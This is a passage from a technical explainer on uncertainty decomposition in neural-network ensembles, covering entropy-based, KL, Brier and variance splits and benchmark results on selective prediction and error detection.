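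If the ensemble answers with its averaged prediction (row B of the table), the entropy of the average, 0.562, is the aleatoric part, and any epistemic uncertainty is added to it. If a randomly drawn member answers and the averaged prediction is used as the truth (cell C2), the same entropy is the total uncertainty and already includes the disagreement term of 0.063. The two entropies are usually interpreted as in C2.

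Most ensembles answer with the averaged prediction, and Schweighofer and colleagues themselves call the random draw unrealistic in practice. For an ensemble that averages, cell B2 compares the average with itself, so it always gives zero epistemic uncertainty. To get a positive number, the developer has to use column 1 or column 3. Unlike column 2, which is always finite, both can give infinite values if a model that stands in for the truth gives zero probability to a class that the predicting model considers possible.

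The names also depend on the order of the two distributions in the cross-entropy. If we swap them, the cross-entropy is the expected log loss of the system's forecast. When the ensemble predicts with its average and we treat each member in turn as the truth, the total is again the entropy of the average, and its aleatoric part is the average entropy. Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that the swapped order produces the same set of expressions under different names. They prefer their own order because nobody can predict with the true model, so its entropy is not a property of the system in use. The swapped order seems more natural when the score is meant to predict the loss on real labels. The choice of order doesn't affect how any given expression ranks inputs.

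### Expected pairwise KL divergence

The epistemic part in cell C3 is the expected pairwise KL divergence, which compares every member with every member:

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{(i)} \,\|\, p^{(j)}\right)$$

To relate it to the disagreement term, insert the averaged prediction into the logarithm:

$$\ln \frac{p_k^{(i)}}{p_k^{(j)}} = \ln \frac{p_k^{(i)}}{\bar p_k} + \ln \frac{\bar p_k}{p_k^{(j)}}$$

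Now multiply by $p_k^{(i)}$, sum over the classes and average over $i$ and $j$. The first term on the right doesn't involve $j$, so it becomes the mean divergence from the members to the average, which is the disagreement term. In the second term, only the weight $p_k^{(i)}$ depends on $i$, and its mean is $\bar p_k$. What remains is the mean divergence from the average to the members:

$$\text{pairwise KL} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{(m)} \,\|\, \bar p\right) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\bar p \,\|\, p^{(m)}\right)$$

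The last sum is the reverse mutual information. It is the epistemic part in cell B3.

For the opposed pair, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the divergence from either member to the other is 1.758, and from each member to itself it is 0. The mean over all four combinations is 0.879, which is the sum of the disagreement term, 0.368, and its reverse, 0.511.

Published formulas use different divisors. Schweighofer and colleagues divide by M(M − 1), which leaves out comparisons of a member with itself and gives 1.758 for this pair. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a collection of uncertainty scores for language models, divides by half that number. For a fixed ensemble size, the divisor doesn't change how inputs rank by pairwise divergence, but it can change how they rank by a total that adds the average entropy. An advantage of dividing by M(M − 1) is that, if the members come from independent training runs,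 the expected value doesn't depend on the ensemble's size, whereas the disagreement term tends to grow with it.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, argued that the pairwise divergence should replace the disagreement term. They objected that the disagreement term treats the averaged prediction as the true model, although any member could be the true one. The averaged prediction may not match any member's. If half the members give a coin landing heads a probability of 1 and the other half give it a probability of 0, the average describes a fair coin, which no member predicts.

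For the coin that nobody has tossed, the usual split counts 28% of the uncertainty as epistemic. The expected pairwise divergence is 0.5, the same as the average entropy, so using it as the epistemic part raises the share to 50%. This only partly fixes the low score for complete ignorance, because the belief that the coin has either two heads or two tails still scores higher, with an infinite pairwise divergence.

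The pairwise divergence also has no ln M limit, so it can't saturate as the disagreement term does. But a single tiny probability can dominate it. Suppose one member gives class 2 a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it 0.2. Both members favour class 1, and the disagreement term is only 0.075, far below the opposed pair's 0.368. The pairwise divergence, however, is 0.967, above the opposed pair's 0.879. Raising the first member's probability from one in a billion to one in a million would hardly affect any decision, but it would lower the pairwise divergence to 0.621.

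Researchers disagree about whether the new measure gives a clean split. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) held that only the disagreement term separates cleanly into total and aleatoric uncertainty. Schweighofer and colleagues (2023) call this a mistake, because the pairwise divergence and the average entropy add up to the mean cross-entropy between members. For the opposed pair, the sum is 0.325 + 0.879 = 1.204, which is more than ln 2 = 0.693, the highest entropy possible with two classes. The split is therefore clean only if we accept a total that is not the entropy of any prediction.

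### Why Malinin and Gales used the reverse form for text

A translation system or speech recogniser generates its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole sentence is the product of these conditional probabilities. We can apply the same definitions as before by treating every possible sentence as a class, but there are too many sentences to compute the entropy of the average or the other measures exactly. A vocabulary of 40,000 tokens allows about 10⁹² different sequences of 20 tokens, and each one would need its own pass through the model.

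The alternative is to estimate them from a sample. Malinin and Gales wanted estimates that need no computation beyond what the ensemble already does to produce its output. The entropy of the average meets this condition. It is an expected value under the averaged prediction, so we can let the ensemble generate some sentences and average minus the log of their probabilities. (Malinin and Gales divide by sentence length, because longer sentences tend to have higher entropy.)

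The disagreement term doesn't meet the condition because it is an expected value under each member's own distribution, so it requires sentences generated by every member separately. The same is true of the pairwise divergence. Averaging the token-by-token disagreement along the ensemble's own sentences takes less compute, but the result doesn't approach the correct value however many sentences we use.

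In the reverse form, the expected value is under the averaged prediction, so the ensemble's own sentences are the right sample. With $S$ sentences $y_s$ of length $L_s$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{1}{L_s} \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln \frac{\bar P(y_s)}{P^{(m)}(y_s)}$$

where $\bar P$ is the ensemble's probability for the sentence and $P^{(m)}$ is that of member $m$. The members have already computed these probabilities while generating the sentence, so the estimate costs almost nothing, and it approaches the exact value as $S$ grows.

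This holds for random samples. Covering the distribution well would take too many random samples, so Malinin and Gales took their sentences from beam search, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial outputs at each step. They weighted each sentence according to its probability. The estimate covers only the most likely part of the distribution.

When an ensemble predicts sentences rather than single labels, it can average the members' probabilities for the whole sentence or separately at each token. Suppose one member always writes "a a" and the other always writes "b b". Whole-sentence averaging gives each of these a probability of 0.5, for an entropy of 0.693. Averaging at each token also allows "a b" and "b a", which doubles the entropy to 1.386. Only whole-sentence averaging fits the definitions above, because it assumes that one model produced the entire sentence.

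However, averaging at every token worked slightly better in practice. With ensembles of ten translation models, it raised the English-to-German BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 29.9 to 30.1. Malinin and Gales suspect that token-level averaging suits beam search, which makes its decisions token by token. They also found the reverse form to be the most informative measure of disagreement for these tasks.

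The reverse form has no upper limit, which is also the main weakness of the pairwise divergence. It also doesn't fit the usual split. Adding it to the entropy of the average gives the total in cell B3, so the entropy of the average has to serve as the aleatoric part.

### Replacing the log loss

Entropy is the uncertainty measure that corresponds to the log loss, but forecasts can also be scored with other losses. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) derives a split for any loss in a broad class. It starts from the risk at one input, which is the expected loss of a prediction when the label follows the true probabilities. This risk is the sum of the Bayes risk and the excess risk. The Bayes risk is the expected loss of a forecaster who states the true probabilities, and it corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty.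 The excess risk is the additional expected loss of the actual prediction, and it corresponds to epistemic uncertainty.

Their results cover strictly proper scoring rules, the losses for which stating the true probabilities is the only way to get the lowest expected loss. Each of them comes from a convex function $G$, one that curves upward. The Bayes risk is $-G(p^*)$, and the excess risk of a prediction $p$ is a Bregman divergence:

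$$D_G(p^* \,\|\, p) = G(p^*) - G(p) - \sum_k G'_k(p)\,(p^*_k - p_k)$$

Here $G'_k$ is the slope of $G$ in the direction of class $k$. Geometrically, we draw the flat surface that touches $G$ at $p$ and measure how far $G$ lies above it at $p^*$. When $G$ is minus the entropy, this gap is the KL divergence. When $G$ is the sum of squared probabilities minus 1, it is the squared distance between the two predictions.

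We still don't know the true probabilities, so we again need stand-ins. We use the averaged prediction as the forecast and each member in turn as the truth. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* gives the resulting splits for three common losses. The values below are for the opposed pair and the unequal pair.

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Opposed pair | Unequal pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
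| Log | $H(\bar p)$ | mean of $H(p^{(m)})$ | 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368 | 0.562 = 0.499 + 0.063 |
| Brier | $1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2$ | mean of $1 - \sum_k (p_k^{(m)})^2$ | 0.50 = 0.18 + 0.32 | 0.375 = 0.330 + 0.045 |
| Zero-one | $1 - \max_k \bar p_k$ | mean of $1 - \max_k p_k^{(m)}$ | 0.5 = 0.1 + 0.4 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 |

Under the Brier score, the epistemic part is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. The aleatoric part is the chance of a wrong answer if we guess the label at random according to a member's probabilities, averaged over the members. Under zero-one loss, the total and the aleatoric part are the two versions of the maximum-probability score.

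Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes (0.9, 0.1) has the same expected loss after announcing (0.6, 0.4), because both give class 1 the higher probability. The epistemic part can therefore be zero even when the members give different probabilities, as it is for the unequal pair. This is a flaw if we want to know whether the members agree on the probabilities, but it may be an advantage if we only care about the predicted class. In the study's active learning tests, the zero-one version chose the most useful examples.

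These splits address the objection that entropy suits only a forecaster who has to state probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* applies them to selective prediction, where a system may decline a fixed number of inputs and is judged by its average loss on the rest. The expected loss is lowest if the system declines the inputs with the highest expected loss. An input's expected loss, calculated from the ensemble's predictions, is its total uncertainty under the same loss. The paper concludes that total uncertainty is the right score for this task, and that using the task to judge aleatoric or epistemic scores tests them on something they aren't designed for. The argument doesn't guarantee the best result on real data, since the ensemble's predictions can be wrong.

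Kotelevskii and Panov also try other stand-ins. Either the averaged prediction or each member can stand in for the truth, and the same goes for the forecast, which gives four estimates of the excess risk. For the log loss, these are the pairwise divergence, the disagreement term, the reverse mutual information and zero, which are the epistemic parts in rows B and C, columns 2 and 3, of the grid. For every strictly proper loss, the pairwise version is the sum of the disagreement term and its reverse. Under the Brier score this adds nothing new, because squared distance is the same in both directions and the pairwise version is therefore exactly twice the summed variance, or 0.64 for the opposed pair.

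Kotelevskii and Panov show that the best estimate of the excess risk depends on whether the ensemble overestimates or underestimates the total risk on a given input, which we can't know in advance. They recommend the average entropy as an estimate of the Bayes risk, arguing that it is an upper bound on the true value. A coin that happens to be fair but hasn't been tossed yet is a counterexample to that bound.

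They acknowledge a deeper limitation, which is that the definition of risk requires true label probabilities for every input. If a classifier trained on cats and dogs receives a photograph of a pigeon, there is no correct way to split the probability between "cat" and "dog". The excess risk has no clear meaning on such inputs, so there is less reason to expect it to detect unfamiliar images well.

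The choice of loss also matters in practice. Kotelevskii and Panov sometimes got poor results when they trained ensembles with one scoring rule and measured uncertainty with another. Developers usually train classifiers with the log loss, which is a reason to measure uncertainty with entropy even if the final decision is about a single class.

### Variance for numerical predictions

An ensemble can also predict a number, such as tomorrow's temperature. Each member then usually gives a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, many researchers follow Depeweg and colleagues (2018) in splitting the variance of the combined prediction:

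$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

The mean of the members' variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means is the epistemic part. Suppose one member predicts 18 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, and another predicts 22 degrees with a standard deviation of 3. The aleatoric part is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, the epistemic part is 4, and the total variance is 9.

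Entropy works badly for numerical predictions because its continuous version can be negative and changes with the unit of measurement. A Gaussian forecast with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has an entropy of −0.88 nats, and the same forecast in centimetres has 3.72. The averaged prediction is also a mixture of Gaussians, whose entropy has no simple formula, so we have to estimate it by sampling. The variance of a mixture is easy to compute, and a change of unit multiplies every part of the variance by the same factor.

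But variance ignores the shape of the prediction. If half the members put all their probability on 18 degrees and half on 22, the total variance is 4, the same as if every member predicts 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. Yet every member gives 20 degrees zero probability in the first case, while it is the most likely outcome in the second. The total variance doesn't distinguish these cases, though its two parts do, since all of the variance is epistemic in the first and aleatoric in the second.

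### Splits for each class

A disagreement term of 0.3 nats can mean that the members are torn between two harmless diagnoses, or between a harmless one and a dangerous one. The 2024 study *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* deals with this by turning a problem with K classes into K yes-or-no questions. For the question "is it class $k$?", the variance of the answer splits as

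$$\bar p_k(1 - \bar p_k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_k^{(m)}\left(1 - p_k^{(m)}\right) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(p_k^{(m)} - \bar p_k\right)^2$$

For class 1 in the opposed pair, the split is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. Adding the split for class 2 gives the Brier split, 0.50 = 0.18 + 0.32, as the class-by-class splits always do when added up. The variance shows which class is in doubt and depends only on how far apart the members are.

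This last property causes trouble for rare classes, as Toure and Stephens argue. The variance of a probability with mean $\bar p_k$ can't exceed $\bar p_k(1 - \bar p_k)$. If the average probability of a serious disease is 0.01, the variance is at most 0.0099, however strongly the members disagree about it. They divide by the mean to compensate:

$$C_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\,\bar p_k}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the members' probabilities for class $k$. The formula comes from the second-order expansion of entropy, so the $C_k$ add up to approximately the disagreement term.

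Suppose four of five members give a rare disease a probability of 0.001 and the fifth gives it 0.046. The mean is 0.01, the variance is 0.000324, and $C_k$ is 0.0162. That is fifty times the $C_k$ of a common class with the same variance and a mean of 0.5, which would be about 0.0003. Toure and Stephens used $C_k$ for the severe grades to decide which eye photographs to pass to a doctor, and this reduced the selective risk, their measure of missed severe cases, by 34.7% compared with using the disagreement term.

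$C_k$ is inaccurate for rare classes, where the correction matters most. The exact share for each class is the mean of $p_k^{(m)} \ln (p_k^{(m)}/\bar p_k)$ over the members, and these shares add up exactly to the disagreement term. For the rare disease the exact share is 0.0122, so $C_k$ overstates it by a third. In an extreme case, where one member in a hundred is certain of the disease and the others rule it out, $C_k$ is 0.495 and the exact share is 0.046. Toure and Stephens treat the high upper bound of $C_k$ as an advantage, and it may be one for a hospital that fears missed cases. But $C_k$ is then a separate warning for rare classes rather than a share of the disagreement term.

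They check for this problem with the ratio of the next term in the expansion to $C_k$, and in their experiments they treat values above 0.3 as a warning. The ratio is 0.9 for the five members in the disease example, so $C_k$ may often be unreliable for rare classes to which only one or two members assign much probability. They also list as an advantage that the sum of the $C_k$ always rises when beliefs spread out around the same average, but the disagreement term has the same property.

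### Variance-gated ensembles

Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, keep the entropy split but change the members' probabilities before applying it. For each class they compute a weight between 0 and 1, the gate:

$$\Gamma_k = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar p_k}{c_k\, s_k}\right)$$

Here $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the members' probabilities for class $k$, computed with the divisor M − 1, and $c_k$ is a positive constant that the network can learn during training. The gate is close to 1 if the average probability is large compared with the spread, and close to 0 if the members disagree a lot about an unlikely class. The method multiplies each member's probabilities by the gates and rescales them to sum to 1. The two entropies, computed from the new probabilities, then give the total and aleatoric uncertainty.

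They also propose a score for use after training, which combines the gap between the two leading classes with the spread of the members' probabilities for those classes. They argue that whether to trust a prediction depends on whether the ensemble can separate the leading classes, so disagreement about unlikely classes is irrelevant. The score works with any ensemble, but the gates work as a training step only if the members are separately trained networks or output layers.

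For the unequal pair with both constants set to 1, the gates are 0.971 for class 1 and 0.692 for class 2, which changes the members from (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) to (0.927, 0.073) and (0.678, 0.322). The entropy of the average falls from 0.562 to 0.497, and the disagreement term falls from 0.063 to 0.052. When there are only two classes, they have the same spread, so with equal constants the gates always favour the leading class, and disagreement makes the ensemble look more certain. The opposed pair doesn't change, because its two classes also have the same mean. Learned constants may behave differently, and with many classes the gates can also remove probability from classes that only one member supports.

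Gillis and colleagues motivate the method by the cost of the pairwise KL divergence, which compares M² pairs of members. That cost is avoidable. Because the cross-entropy is linear in its first argument, the expected pairwise divergence equals

$$-\sum_k \bar p_k \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln p_k^{(m)}\right) - \bar H$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy. This takes one pass over the members, and for the opposed pair it gives 1.204 − 0.325 = 0.879, as before. Multiplying by M/(M − 1) gives the version without self-comparisons. The stronger argument for variance gating is therefore its focus on the leading classes, and the cost is an extra set of constants and a gate whose exponential shape is, as Gillis and colleagues acknowledge, one choice among several.

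## Which score better finds wrong predictions

If an ensemble answers with the top class of its averaged prediction, and that prediction gives the true probability of every class, the chance that the answer is wrong is one minus the top probability. This is the maximum-probability score.

If a score ranks inputs by their probability of error, no other score can rank errors better on average. Suppose the answers to two inputs are wrong with probabilities $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is larger. The AUROC counts only pairs in which one answer is wrong and the other is right. The probability that only the first answer is wrong is $a(1-b)$, and the probability that only the second is wrong is $b(1-a)$. The difference is $a - b$, so ranking the first input higher is always better on average. In selective prediction, declining the inputs with the highest probability of error also leaves the highest expected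 accuracy on the rest.

Entropy can break this order because it is higher for (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) than for (0.5, 0.5, 0), although the first prediction has a 0.4 chance of error and the second 0.5. Suppose a classifier makes each of these predictions on 100 inputs and has to decline half of them. We expect 60 of the remaining 100 answers to be right if it declines by the maximum-probability score, and 50 if it declines by entropy. The AUROC is about 55% for the maximum-probability score and 45% for entropy, which is worse than guessing.

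The mismatch can be larger with more classes. With 1,000 classes, a prediction that gives its top class 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly has an entropy of 1.016. An even split between two classes has a lower entropy, 0.693, although it is wrong 50% of the time and the first prediction is wrong only 10% of the time.

With two classes, the entropy of the averaged prediction ranks inputs exactly as the maximum-probability score does, so by this argument it should find wrong predictions better than the average entropy does. For example, the average entropy would rank the opposed pair and the leaning pair in the wrong order.

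### What kind of calibration the argument needs

The probabilities don't have to be exactly right to find wrong predictions. If an ensemble is underconfident by a similar amount everywhere, the order of the inputs by uncertainty stays the same. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation greatly reduced the calibration error of an ordinary network, but ranked errors only about as well as that network did.

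Calibration in the usual sense is not enough, however, because it only requires that 75% of the answers given with 75% confidence are right. Suppose the averaged prediction is (0.75, 0.25) on 200 inputs. On 100 of them both members give (0.75, 0.25), and the ensemble makes 20 errors. On the other 100 the members give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), and the ensemble makes 30 errors. The ensemble is wrong on 25% of the 200 inputs, so it is calibrated. But the maximum-probability score gives all of them the same value, so a score that includes disagreement could still improve on it.

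The average entropy would do worse here. It is 0.562 when the members agree and 0.499 when they don't, so it ranks the inputs with fewer errors as more uncertain. If the error counts were reversed, the average entropy would be the better score. Which entropy works better therefore depends partly on whether, when the members disagree, ensembles are wrong more or less often than their averaged prediction implies.

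### Results when the averaged prediction answers

Schweighofer and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They shrank the Tiny-ImageNet photographs to 32×32 pixels to match the other datasets. They trained ensembles of ten networks for 100 epochs and repeated the experiment five times. The main results are for ResNet-18, but DenseNet-169 and RegNet-Y led to similar conclusions.

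The table gives the AUARC in percent, averaged over the four datasets. Each column is for a different answering model, and each row is for a different score used to decide which inputs to decline. The standard deviation of each value over the five runs is between 0.05 and 0.11.

| Score | Averaged prediction answers | One fixed member answers | A random member answers each input |
|---|---|---|---|
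| Average entropy | 90.11 | 87.95 | 88.63 |
| Entropy of the average | 90.23 | 88.12 | 88.79 |
| Mean cross-entropy between members | 90.30 | 88.22 | 88.90 |
| Disagreement term | 90.07 | 88.12 | 88.75 |
| Fixed member's own entropy | 89.20 | 87.50 | 87.61 |
| Fixed member's mean cross-entropy with the members | 89.46 | 88.24 | 87.96 |
| Declining at random | 83.02 | 79.67 | 80.53 |

When the averaged prediction is used as the answer, the entropy of the average scores 0.12 points higher than the average entropy, about twice the standard deviation. The difference is likely to be real, because all the scores in a run rank the same predictions, so much of the variation between runs probably affects them equally. But it amounts to about one more correct answer per thousand. Using either entropy to decide when to decline to answer, instead of declining at random, adds about 7 points.

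The best score in this column is the mean cross-entropy between members, which is the average entropy plus the expected pairwise KL divergence. (The caption of the original table labels it an epistemic measure, but the figures are those of the total.) We can compare it with the two entropies by writing all three in the form

$$\bar H + w\,\bigl(H(\bar p) - \bar H\bigr)$$

where $w$ is the weight on the disagreement term. The average entropy has $w = 0$ and the entropy of the average has $w = 1$. The pairwise divergence is the disagreement term plus its reverse, and the two are nearly equal when the members differ little, so the mean cross-entropy corresponds to a weight of roughly 2.

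The AUARC rises with this weight in all three columns, by 0.07 to 0.17 points per step. This suggests that, on inputs where the members disagree, ensembles are wrong slightly more often than their averaged prediction implies. This may be partly because ten members show only about 90% of the disagreement of a very large ensemble. The AUARC doesn't keep rising indefinitely, because the disagreement term alone does worse than the mean cross-entropy in every column.

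The misclassification results were similar. The mean cross-entropy between members had the highest AUROC whether the answer came from the averaged prediction or a random member. The conclusions were also much the same on each of the four datasets.

### Matching the score to the model that answers

Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty score should match the model that makes the prediction. Their results support this when the answer comes from the averaged prediction. Using one member's entropy to decide which of the ensemble's answers to withhold gives 89.20, about a point less than using the entropy of the averaged prediction.

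The evidence is much weaker when a single member answers. The fixed member's mean cross-entropy with the members has the highest AUARC, 88.24, but the mean cross-entropy between all members reaches 88.22, and this difference is well within the spread. The fixed member's own entropy, the most obvious matching score, has the lowest AUARC of all the total and aleatoric scores, 87.50. The appendix nevertheless describes scores based on the single model as performing well overall. The best score for detecting the fixed member's errors by AUROC was its mean KL divergence to the members, which measures how far their predictions are from its own.

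Matching also doesn't explain the order of the two main scores. If a random member answers, the framework treats the average entropy as the aleatoric uncertainty of the prediction, yet the entropy of the average does better, 88.79 against 88.63. It also does better in every other column. An operator who runs one network but can compute an ensemble's predictions should therefore use an ensemble score to decide when to trust that network.

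Adversarial examples are an extreme case of errors by a single network. Schweighofer and colleagues took test images that one member classified correctly, changed the pixels very slightly, and kept the altered images that the member then got wrong. They measured how well each score separated these images from the originals. With FGSM, a simple attack, the ensemble's two entropies and its other measures of total uncertainty worked better than the measures of disagreement.

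With PGD, a stronger attack, disagreement worked best. The fooled network was more confident on the altered images than on the originals, so using its own entropy to tell them apart was worse than guessing. The entropy of the average was still slightly higher on the altered images, presumably because the attack didn't fool all the other members as thoroughly. This kind of attack can therefore defeat error detection that relies on a network's own confidence.

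### How much of the gain comes from the score

An ensemble can improve selective prediction by giving better answers or by ranking them better. The results of Schweighofer and colleagues let us separate these two effects:

1. A fixed member that declines inputs by its own entropy reaches 87.50.
2. The same member with the same answers reaches 88.12 if it declines by the entropy of the average.
3. The averaged prediction, with the same score, reaches 90.23.

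Of the total gain of 2.73 points, 0.62 comes from the better score and 2.11 from better answers. The gain from better answers may be somewhat too high, because the fixed member seems to have been less accurate than most. Its plain accuracy is 79.67%, compared with 80.53% when a random member is drawn for each input. The gain from better answers is 1.44 points when measured from the random member's 88.79 instead, which is still twelve times the difference between the two entropies when the averaged prediction answers.

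The score gains this much only if the members are separately trained networks. Schweighofer and colleagues repeated the test with the Laplace approximation and with MC dropout, which makes members by switching off random units of one network. The AUARC figures below are for answers from the averaged prediction. The original network is the trained network for the Laplace approximation, the network without dropout for MC dropout, and the fixed member for the deep ensemble.

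| Members from | Original network's entropy | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement term | Declining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 89.20 | 90.23 | 90.11 | 90.07 | 83.02 |
| MC dropout | 87.24 | 86.97 | 86.94 | 85.77 | 79.30 |
| Laplace approximation | 87.35 | 86.96 | 86.83 | 86.37 | 79.36 |

With MC dropout and the Laplace approximation, the two methods that take less compute, the original network's entropy finds wrong predictions better than all three ensemble scores, and the disagreement term does clearly worse than the others. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that these methods only test how sensitive the predictions are to small changes around the original network. The ensemble members are also less accurate. Drawing a random Laplace member for each input gives an accuracy of 76.56%, against 79.72% for the original network. The entropy of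 the averaged prediction still does better than the average of the members' entropies, but with MC dropout the difference is only 0.03 points, which is less than the spread.

### ImageNet and the single-network baseline

In their November 2026 *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues tested selective prediction on full-size ImageNet photographs. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 20 epochs, built deep ensembles of ten networks, and repeated each method with three seeds. They rejected inputs using each method's own measure of total uncertainty, which for deep ensembles is the entropy of the averaged prediction. For the CIFAR-10 tests, they trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch.

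| Method | AUARC, ImageNet | AUARC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.997 |
| Credal ensembling | 0.931 | 0.997 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| SubEnsemble | 0.902 | 0.994 |

The deep ensemble scored highest on ImageNet, but only 0.008 above the single network, and several ensembles that need less compute scored below the single network. This result may understate the advantage of deep ensembles, because all ten members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of fine-tuning. They were probably more alike than ten networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, nearly every method scored close to the maximum.

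The AUARC depends on the quality of both the answers and the score, and the benchmark doesn't list plain accuracy beside it. Comparing the deep ensemble with credal ensembling helps separate the two, because both methods train their members in the same way and answer with the same averaged prediction. Credal ensembling differs only in its uncertainty score, which is the highest entropy that any weighted average of the members' predictions can have. The answers should therefore be practically the same, and the drop in AUARC on ImageNet, from 0.935 for the deep ensemble to 0.931 for credal ensembling, should come almost entirely from the score. This drop is half of the deep ensemble's lead over the single network.

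### Entropy, Brier and maximum probability on real predictions

Hofman and colleagues also kept each method's predictions fixed and changed only the loss behind the score. They chose which inputs to decline using the averaged prediction's entropy, its maximum-probability score, or its total uncertainty under the Brier score. All three scores are computed from the averaged prediction, so the comparison doesn't test whether to average before or after scoring.

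They report the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate on the answered inputs, averaged over every share of inputs the system could answer. The table gives it in percent, and lower is better.

| Dataset and method | Entropy | Maximum probability | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, SubEnsemble | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, MC dropout | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
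| ImageNet, deep ensemble | 6.55 | 6.76 | 6.49 |
| ImageNet, SubEnsemble | 9.80 | 7.52 | 7.71 |
| ImageNet, Bayesian neural network | 7.02 | 8.00 | 7.05 |
| ImageNet, Laplace approximation | 8.43 | 7.77 | 7.89 |

Hofman and colleagues call the three measures nearly interchangeable for selective prediction. This fits CIFAR-10, where almost all the differences are within the spread across seeds, better than it fits ImageNet. On ImageNet, the maximum-probability score was the best of the three for three of the eight methods they tested and the worst for the other five.

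For the deep ensemble on ImageNet, entropy beats the maximum-probability score by 0.21 points, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for each. This contradicts the calibration argument, so at least one of its premises must be false in this case. When two predictions have the same top probability, the one with higher entropy must tend to be wrong more often, which wouldn't happen if the top probability were the exact chance of being right.

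SubEnsemble, which trains ten output layers on one shared network body, shows the opposite. Switching from entropy to the maximum-probability score cuts its average error rate from 9.80% to 7.52%, which would raise its AUARC from 0.902 to about 0.925, almost level with the single network. Its answers stay the same. The cause is probably the same as in the 1,000-class example, where small probabilities spread over many classes make a fairly reliable prediction look very uncertain. The Brier version was never the worst of the three on ImageNet, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer who can't test the alternatives.

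### Disagreement and noisy labels

Errors can come from random labels as well as from poorly trained members. Kotelevskii and Panov trained ensembles of 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, on copies of both datasets with some labels randomly shuffled, and on a version of CIFAR-10 with missing classes. They used the VGG19 and ResNet-18 architectures and measured how well three kinds of estimate detected wrong predictions. The figures are AUROC in percent.

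| Dataset | Aleatoric estimates | Epistemic estimates | Total estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.53 | 94.65 | 94.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.47 | 82.90 | 86.83 |
| CIFAR-10, missing classes | 93.73 | 83.23 | 91.14 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy labels | 81.00 | 74.35 | 80.97 |
| CIFAR-100, noisy labels | 82.64 | 72.30 | 82.45 |

The epistemic estimates, which include the disagreement term, are as good as the others on clean CIFAR-10 and 7 to 10 points worse on the two noisy datasets. When all the members have learned that a label is unpredictable, they agree on an uncertain prediction, and their low disagreement does not help identify the error. This is a clear reason not to use the disagreement term alone when training labels are unreliable.

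The table doesn't show which of the two entropies is better at finding wrong predictions. Each figure is an average over several estimates, and both the aleatoric and the total columns include the entropy of the averaged prediction.

### Error detection across many methods

On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found little difference between uncertainty methods at detecting wrong predictions. Most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of a single ordinary network's. These figures use the best of up to fourteen scores for each method, so they don't show how much a poor choice of score would lower the AUROC. They also found that the score a method was originally published with sometimes limited its performance.

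Two evidential methods, which train one network to output a distribution over possible predictions, had considerably better AUROCs than the rest. But they were less accurate classifiers, and their advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy. A classifier can raise its AUROC by making more errors that are easy to recognise, which doesn't help its users. The two methods also lost their lead when measured by the area under the accuracy curve, which counts those errors. Every method scored above 0.91 on that measure except the Mahalanobis score, which isn't designed to find errors on familiar images, and only a few beat the single network.

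The researchers then corrupted the photographs with increasing severity. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25% at the highest level, but the AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy. The ranking of the methods also differed substantially between the two datasets on nine of the thirteen tasks in the benchmark. A score that finds errors well on CIFAR-10 may not be the best choice for a larger classifier, so a developer would do better to compare scores on labelled data from the intended application.

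## Which score better finds inputs unlike the training data

We would expect the disagreement term to do best at out-of-distribution detection. All members fit the same labels during training, so they should agree on familiar inputs. Far from the training data, the labels no longer constrain them, and networks with different random starts should make different predictions. Many researchers have therefore treated disagreement as a direct sign that an input is unfamiliar, and as the reason ensembles detect such inputs better than single networks.

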